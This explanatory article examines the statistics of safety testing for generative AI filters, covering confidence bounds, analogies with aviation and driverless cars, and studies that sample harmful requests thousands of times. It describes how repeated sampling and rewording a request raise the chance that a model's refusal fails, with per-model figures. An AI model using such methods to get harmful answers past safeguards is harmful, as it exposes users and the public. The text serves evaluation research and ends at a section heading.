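# Why finite tests cannot show that a generative AI's safety filter never misses

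## What a clean test result shows

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that checks the inputs or outputs of a generative AI system and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. Companies use these filters on chatbots and image generators to stop, for example, instructions for making weapons or sexual images of real people. They test the filter before release, and the best result they can report is a clean one, meaning that no harmful output appeared in the test. A clean result is evidence that harmful outputs are rare. How rare depends on the number of trials, and the formula for this, which statisticians have had since the 1930s, never gives zero, however many trials are run.

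### How a generator draws its output

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can list them all and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. A tester can only sample some responses and check them. For a well-trained model, the total probability of harmful responses may be tiny, though Nazeri and colleagues note that it is rarely exactly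 zero.

Two settings, temperature and the random seed, affect which response the system produces. Temperature controls how strongly the system favours likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token of a reply opens a refusal with probability 99 percent and a compliant answer with probability 1 percent. At temperature 0.5 the system in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the probability of a compliant opening drops to about 1 in 10,000. At temperature 0 the system always takes the likeliest token, so the reply opens as a refusal every time. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random draws, and changing it can give a different response to the same prompt. Most image generators turn random noise into a picture step by step, so a new seed gives a new output there too.

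A prompt filter checks the request before the generator starts, and an output filter checks the response, either during generation or once it is complete. Many services use both. A prompt filter is usually a fixed calculation, so a prompt that passes once will pass again. However, the generator produces a new output each time, and the output filter could make a mistake on any of them. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful output that the filter lets through.

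Because the same prompt can lead to different outputs, some researchers run stability tests, in which they send the same prompts many times and count how often the safety verdict changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each, so each model answered each request 20 times. The models had no separate filter and were protected only by their training to refuse. A second model acted as judge (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful) and labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average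 share of requests with a changing label fell from 25 to 11 percent.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the outputs fully repeatable. At that setting, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B returned identical text under all five seeds for 73 percent of the requests, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent. According to Larsen, the likely cause is rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models.

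When a request gets a refusal 20 times out of 20, the probability of something other than a refusal, averaged over the settings, could still be as high as 14 percent.

### From clean trials to an upper bound

The harm rate, p, is the probability that one response, drawn under stated conditions, is harmful and reaches the user. A trial is one independent draw counted in the test, and it comes out clean with probability 1 − p. Because the trials are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

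Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 100. Then 100 trials will all be clean 37 percent of the time, 200 trials 13 percent of the time, and 299 trials just under 5 percent of the time. A tester who has seen 299 clean trials can therefore reason that, if the rate were 1 in 100 or worse, a result this good would turn up less than once in twenty such tests. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance equals exactly 5 percent. To find it, set

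(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p is about 3. Read one way, n clean trials put the bound at about 3/n. Read the other way, ruling out a rate of p takes about 3/p clean trials. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out the general method, which also covers tests with failures, in 1934. The shortcut for zero failures became known as the rule of three after James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest risk compatible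 with each series ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients it included.

The same rule gives the trial counts for a filter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists them for harm rates down to 1 in 100,000. The table below adds a row for 1 in a million, the counts for 99 percent confidence, and the number of harmful outputs expected in a million uses if the true rate is the one in the first column.

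| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Harmful outputs expected in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1 |

Lowering the claimed upper limit on the miss rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more.

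The 95 percent describes the method, not the particular filter. If many testers each computed a bound this way, at least 95 percent of their bounds would lie above the true rate, but nobody could tell which ones did not. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, simulated this with 1,000 tests of 100 trials each and a true rate of 3 percent. In 3.8 percent of the tests, the bound was slightly below the true rate. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided bound, which allots half of the 5 percent to a lower limit, so it needs 23 percent more clean trials to reach the same upper figure. For rare harms, Scholz recommends the one-sided bound, the one in the table.

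A Bayesian statistician would object that the rule leaves out what the tester already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) illustrate this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one, which few radiologists would find believable. Winkler and colleagues instead assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly less than five times as risky. With that assumption and the same 167 patients, their 95 percent limit is 0.11 percent.

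That large gain comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues tried a range of starting points that statisticians use to express no prior knowledge, and the limit for the same 167 patients ran from nearly zero to 1.8 percent. A filter with a long record, facing the same kind of users as before, might justify an informed starting point, but a new filter facing attacks that nobody has tried has no such record. The rule of three also has the advantage that two testers with the same data get the same answer.

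### Why the bound stays above zero

The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is positive for every n. With 100 clean trials it is 2.95 percent, and Scholz points out that no outcome of a 100-trial test can give a lower one. With 3 million clean trials it is 1 in a million. However large a test is, a system with a low enough nonzero harm rate will pass it almost every time. A system that produces one harmful output in 60 million responses would produce none in a 3-million-trial test 95 times out of 100, the same result as a system that never fails. Scholz calls p = 0 a very strong statement because it means that no failure will ever occur, however many trials are run.

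Bayesian methods also cannot prove from a clean test result that a filter never misses. If a tester initially assigns all probability to miss rates above zero, the result cannot shift any of it to zero. The tester can reach a high probability that the rate is exactly zero only if they gave zero some probability before testing.

Testing could show that a safety filter never misses only if testers could check every output. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), which manufacturers use when an inspection finds no defects, distinguishes a finite lot of items from a process that keeps producing them. An inspector who checks every item in a finite lot knows how many are defective, and that number can be zero. A generative AI is a process that keeps producing outputs, so there is always another response that no tester has checked.

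One harmful output, if the judge has labelled it correctly, disproves a claim that the failure rate is zero. It also raises the upper bound on that rate. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74 after one failure and 6.30 after two, according to *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table on Hanley's web pages at McGill University. For a test of 3,000 trials, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 with no failures to about 1 in 630 with one and 1 in 480 with two.

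After a single failure, bringing the bound back down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure. The 95 percent confidence level holds only if the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the bound looks acceptable will reach an acceptable bound too often. Repairing the filter after the failure makes it a new system, so strictly speaking its count of clean trials starts again at zero.

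### From the test to a million uses

The formula for the chance of a clean test also gives the chance of a clean year in service. At harm rate p, the probability that at least one harmful output reaches a user over N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day, and they work an example with a million queries a day and a harm probability of 1 in a million. They approximate the probability of at least one harmful output in a day by N × p, which comes to 1, but this approximation holds only while N × p is well below 1. Here N × p is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, and the probability of at least one is 63 percent. No harmful output occurs on 37 percent of days, and two or more occur on 26 percent. Over three days the chance of at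 least one reaches 95 percent, which is the rule of three applied to ordinary use instead of a test.

A company can run 3 million trials without a failure, far more than most published tests, and still be unable to rule out a harmful output every day on a service with a million daily queries. At a billion queries a day, the same failure rate would produce a thousand a day.

A stricter target requires far more testing. Suppose the company wants less than a 5 percent chance of any harmful output over N uses. The harm rate then has to be below about 0.051/N, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 3/0.051, or 58, clean trials for each use covered. At a million queries a day, that is about 58 million clean trials to cover one day and 21 billion to cover a year. Nobody tests on that scale, so a company that says its system will not produce a given output in a year of heavy use must be relying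 on something other than a clean test.

### Harm rate and miss rate

Everything so far concerns the harm rate, which describes the generator and the filter together. The filter's own miss rate is the share of the generator's harmful outputs that it lets through. If the generator produces a harmful output with probability g and the filter has miss rate m, the harm rate is g × m.

A test can come out clean because the generator rarely produces harmful output or because the filter blocks it. If a generator produces one harmful output in 10,000 responses to ordinary prompts and its filter blocks nothing, a test of 2,995 ordinary prompts will still come out clean 74 percent of the time. The tester can then correctly report that the harm rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but the result is no evidence that the filter works.

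To put an upper limit on the filter's miss rate, the tester needs harmful outputs. By the rule of three, showing that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmful outputs, all caught. If the generator produces one harmful output per 10,000 responses, the tester has to draw about 30 million responses to collect that many, and a person or another system has to judge which ones are harmful.

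Medical screening has the same problem. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after one member's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Those negatives put an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 on the rate of false alarms, but they don't show how often the test misses a sick child, because none of those babies was sick. Winkler and colleagues put the disorder's prevalence at 1 in 250,000, so finding 3,000 affected babies by screening everyone would take about 750 million births.

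Unlike doctors, testers of AI filters can create the cases they need. They can write harmful examples, take them from a benchmark, or generate them with a model that has had no safety training, which makes it practical to collect 3,000. But the bound then applies only to outputs of that kind, and the harmful outputs that the real generator produces on its own may be harder to recognise.

The miss rate is also the more useful figure when users are trying to get harmful outputs, because their effort raises g. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful responses, the harm rate for the ordinary users in the example above is 1 in 10 million. For someone whose prompts draw a harmful response half the time, it is 1 in 2,000, even if the filter is no worse at catching those responses. That person could probably get one through with a few thousand automated attempts.

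### Three assumptions

The 3/n figure holds only if the trials are independent, the test prompts are like the ones users send, and the judge makes no errors.

Independence fails when many prompts are variations on one template and, less obviously, when a person is the attacker. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the previous answer. The expert has run one trial, so counting it as a hundred inflates n a hundredfold.

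When the test prompts differ from real ones, a situation known as distribution shift, the bound on the harm rate still holds for the test prompts. But it doesn't limit the harm rate in real use unless the tester can justify a link between the two.

A judge that overlooks harmful outputs can make a failed test look clean. The ASTM standard allows for inspectors who misclassify items, but only if the error rates are well understood and the inspector can quantify them.

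## Flight software and self-driving cars: the same problem in older fields

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free tests decades before generative AI, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even if a system fails at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An airliner also has many systems that can cause a crash.

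### A test lasting 340,000 years

By the rule of three, showing that flight software meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in software that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut it to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

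Finding and fixing bugs does not remove the need for lengthy testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08 percent after six were removed. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about as long as the failure-free test. Testing finds the common bugs first, so those that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

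### The chance that the next trials are clean too

A confidence bound puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but someone deciding whether to put a system into service may want to know the probability that it gets through its next million uses without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to calculate this probability for hours of operation. The calculation for separate trials is short.

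Suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally believable. The chance of n clean trials, averaged over all those values of p, is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same integral, the chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials are clean, given that the first n were:

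(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n clean trials, the chance that the next n are all clean is just over one half. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next billion are all clean is 10,001/1,000,010,001, or about 1 in 100,000. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for hours, a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must likewise first observe a billion failure-free hours.

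For the service with a million queries a day, after 3 million clean trials, the formula gives a 75 percent chance of no failure in the first day, 50 percent in the first three days and less than 1 percent in the first year. The 75 percent is higher than the 37 percent in the earlier calculation because that one used the highest failure rate the test had not ruled out, while this one averages over all the rates that remain plausible. However large n is, the chance falls towards zero as m grows.

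### Evidence from outside the test

An engineer could fairly object that nobody believes flight software is as likely to fail on half its inputs as on one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version of this prior is unrealistic, and they also consider better-informed ones. They require that, after a test of 1,000 failure-free hours, the software have even odds of running for a million hours without a failure. In their mildest example of a prior that meets this requirement, the engineer already gave the software a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test raised that to 50 percent, so nearly all the confidence came from whatever justified the prior.

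One possible justification is the record of the company or method that produced the software. If all n earlier projects succeeded and each counts as a trial, the formula with m = 1 gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one succeeds. After ten successes out of ten, that is 92 percent. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Few methods also had a documented record of producing software this reliable.

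Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

Aviation regulators accepted evidence about the development process anyway. The committee behind the standard for airborne software concluded that no available method could measure the software's failure rate with enough confidence, so the standard gives guidance on good practice and documentation instead of setting a rate. The billion-hour figure excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach fell far short of the assurance needed. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, one of the first airliners to depend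 on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can check, reports that the agency's head of avionics admitted at the time that it could not fully verify the software.

Under guidelines from Britain's nuclear inspectors, a plant's safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure, and the plant had to get the rest of its safety from separate equipment.

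### Redundant versions and the Knight and Leveson experiment

Redundancy works well for hardware. If three computers run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer, the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. Some engineers hoped to do the same for software by having separate teams write three programs from one specification.

Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two programs fail on the same input about three times in a trillion (3p²). At one input per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. A tester could therefore establish a very low failure rate for the whole system by measuring a much higher one for each program. Without independence, the calculation is invalid. Butler and Finelli note that the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1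 in 100 per hour.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written and ran them all on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, often enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Other researchers later got similar results. Using different versions did make a system more reliable, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

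Separately written programs fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing in common tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and that each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 4 million inputs, but they actually do so once in 4,000.

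Testing can't rule out, at the level aviation needs, that two versions of a program tend to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took that as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one. Anyone who multiplies the miss rates of two AI filters placed one behind the other can make the same error.

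### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Car makers have an easier target than aircraft makers because they can compare their systems with human drivers. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

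One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars were really 20 percent safer than people, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

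Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It had driven 50 million of them since March (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026), so the total must have passed 275 million in July.

But the RAND figure assumed no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo may bear no blame, but the human statistics also count deaths regardless of fault. The 2013 national rate would produce about three deaths in 271 million miles. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 20 percent of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate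 comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, roughly 180 instead of more than 1,000. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

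These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's results by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

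Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in response, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That study addresses the age of the cars but not the distracted drivers.

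Together, the data show that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than the average driver on the same streets, but they don't yet show whether the cars kill fewer people.

The total also combines many software releases. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, and safety researchers have long done the same with features such as automatic braking. The pooled figure is good evidence about the company's engineering as a whole, but weaker evidence about the latest release.

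### Staged release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before putting the cars on sale, and they recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo's practice is close to this. It evaluates each new release against set criteria and uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to explain why the risk is acceptable. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a weaker goal than zero crashes. Waymo then uses the mileage to check those judgments.

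Waymo introduces its service to new cities in steps. In July 2026 it announced that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist on board, at first carrying only employees. The company also restricts service when it finds a problem, as it did in May, when it suspended freeway rides in several cities to fix how the cars handle construction sites.

Staged release limits how many people are exposed before a fault shows up, but the statistical problem remains. Under the uniform prior, after a clean stage there is an even chance that another stage of the same length will be clean, and about a 1 percent chance if the next stage has a hundred times as many trips. Fixes between stages can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

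### Where generators differ

Generators are faster to test than aircraft because a tester can draw responses on many machines at once, so 3 million trials cost money but don't take centuries. Cheap trials also help attackers, who are the main reason the comparison with flight software and cars fails.

All the calculations above assume that future use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability figure holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Other drivers make mistakes around a Waymo car, but few are trying to make it crash. Some users of a generator spend hours looking for a prompt that gets past its filter, and when one finds it, thousands of others can copy it. The next-m formula doesn't apply to those prompts, because the attacker did not draw them from the same distribution as the test. Redundancy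 also helps less, because attackers look for inputs that defeat two filters at once, even though such inputs may be very rare in a random sample.

Harmful AI output is also harder to count than crashes. Crash data do need adjusting, because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while about a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts its comparison for this. But it is easy to tell whether an airbag deployed. Whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous depends on who reads it and what they already know, and the judge has to draw a line, as Larsen's judge did between refusals and partial answers.

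## Asking the same question ten thousand times

Responses from a generator are cheap enough that a tester can send one harmful request thousands of times and count how often the refusal fails. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of plainly harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They sent the requests as written, without any jailbreak (a trick of wording or set-up meant to get round a refusal). Five open models, all trained to refuse and running without a separate filter, answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, producing more than 15 million responses in total. A small model fine-tuned as a judge graded each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses graded 0.75 or above as harmful.

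For comparison, they also took the single answer that each model gives at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

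For Llama-3.1-8B, the count went from 5 requests to about 230. The right-hand column counts a request once whether the model answered it harmfully once or 5,000 times in 10,000 tries, so it is not a harm rate.

### One chance in 10,000

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 for some request. The table gives the chance that a test of that request produces no harmful responses, and the upper bound a tester could put on the elicitation probability after such a result.

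| Responses to the request | Chance that all are clean | 95% upper bound if they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.010% |

If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is asked, ten repeats will all be safe 99.9 percent of the time, and a tester would almost always conclude that the refusal is stable. But ten safe responses can't even rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a harmful answer one time in four. After 10,000 repeats, the tester still has a 37 percent chance of having seen no harmful answer.

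If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful response each time it is sent, the expected number of harmful responses is one whether 10,000 people each send it once or one person sends it 10,000 times, which a script can do overnight.

### How two models can swap places

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored the same on their most likely answers. With few samples per request, Llama gave a harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

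In an invented example, model A has a 1 in 10 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is asked any of 20 requests out of 100, and it never fails on the rest. Model B has a 1 in 1,000 chance on 70 of the requests and never fails on the rest. If a tester draws one response to each request, A gives two harmful answers on average and B usually gives none. After 1,000 responses to each request, A has failed on 20 requests and B on about 44. After 10,000, B has failed on all 70.

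Model B is safer when people ask once, because its harm rate over the 100 requests is about 29 times lower. Model A is safer against someone willing to ask thousands of times, because it withstands repeated asking on 80 of the requests, compared with only 30 for B. A benchmark that draws one response per request can detect only the first difference.

### Errors by the judge

Repeated sampling also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, a model that never produces anything harmful will still appear to fail on about 63 percent of requests when each is sampled 10,000 times.

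In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, none of their three automatic judges found a harmful answer. They then drew 100 responses to each request at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found a harmful answer to every request, a fine-tuned classifier found one for 80 percent of the requests, and a larger model applying StrongREJECT's grading criteria found one for 50 percent. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42 percent. The share varied with the judge, but even the lowest estimate was far above the zero found with one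 response per request.

The figures from Angell and colleagues also limit how much judge error can explain. Their judge flagged at least one Olmo response for 17.9 percent of requests. If all of those flags were mistakes, and the judge made mistakes on Llama-3.1-8B at the same rate, errors would account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. This is only a rough limit, because the judge may err more often on Llama's style of answer.

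### A different wording of the same request

Angell and colleagues next asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological weapons and similar hazards, which left 309. The researchers estimated the elicitation probability of each version with a method that needs far fewer samples than direct counting.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer. When asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", its chance was 19 percent, about 200,000 times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful rewording of the same request raised the chance from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent.

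These are the worst of 25 rewordings, and picking the highest of many estimates tends to give an exaggerated figure. But direct sampling confirmed the pattern. Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the worst rewording. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4. Most rewordings kept the meaning of the request, but some softened it. In one, a user who had wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund instead asked for help to proceed legally.

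Consistent results from one wording reveal little about how the filter handles other wordings. Suppose that 1 wording in 25 elicits a harmful answer 19 percent of the time and the other 24 never do. The average harm rate across all wordings is then 0.76 percent. A tester who picks one wording at random and sends it 10,000 times has a 24 in 25 chance of seeing no harmful answers, because all 10,000 responses come from a single sampled wording. A tester who sends 10,000 randomly chosen wordings once each will see about 76 harmful answers.

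Sending one wording many times is still the right way to test what a persistent user can get from that exact request. To learn what users who word the request differently can get, the tester has to spread the responses over many wordings.

### Tests with 20 or 100 repeats

Few testers have the resources to collect 10,000 responses per request. The two main studies that used fewer repeats covered more kinds of request and more settings.

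Larsen ran each request 20 times and got changing labels on 18 to 28 percent of requests. Larsen also separated the effect of the seed from that of the temperature. At temperature 0, five seeds gave more than one label for an average of 7.8 percent of requests across the four models, compared with 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B returned five identical texts for 154 requests at temperature 0, and the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of those requests.

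The instability was concentrated in requests where it is unclear what the model should do. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Inconsistent answers to requests for song lyrics are less worrying than an occasional recipe for a weapon.

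Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, and ten for decisions about release. The calculation behind these numbers treats the majority label over all 20 runs as the truth. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time, three matched 95.1 percent and ten matched 97.8 percent. This method is sensible for measuring what a model usually does, but it doesn't help detect rare harm. A request that the model refuses 19 times and answers once has "refuse" as its majority label, so a test that misses the one answer counts as correct.

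Larsen also worked out how quickly an attacker would succeed. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses was fully compliant. For half of these, the expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two or fewer. The calculation covers only failures that appeared within 20 runs. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of seeing one in 20 runs is 0.2 percent.

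*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses a method borrowed from electronics, where engineers run components hot or at high voltage so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater sent 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, Broadwater ran a test like an ordinary benchmark, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0.

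In the three-response test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8 percent of its responses and Gemma in 19.5 percent. Broadwater converts these rates into about 7,800 and 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, but those figures would hold only for users who send prompts like those in the test.

"Failures" here include harmful answers, gibberish, and evasive answers that never openly refuse. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were evasive answers. The rates of harmful answers alone were 1.3 percent for GPT-OSS and 5.4 percent for Gemma.

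The number of repeats can't explain the contrast between near-perfect scores and these failure rates. The expected failure rate is the same with 3 responses per prompt as with 100, and the larger test only measures it more precisely. The benchmark's half credit for evasive answers explains only part of the gap, because scoring the 100-response results the same way gives Gemma about 0.88, far below 0.978. Some other difference between the two tests must account for the rest.

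Repeating prompts more times reveals those that fail only occasionally. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the 100-response test than in the three-response test. The extra responses were also cheap. Broadwater estimated that testing 225 prompts would cost 6 cents per model with three responses per prompt and 95 cents with 50.

Raising the temperature, the stress the method is named for, had little effect on three of the four models. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8.

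### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

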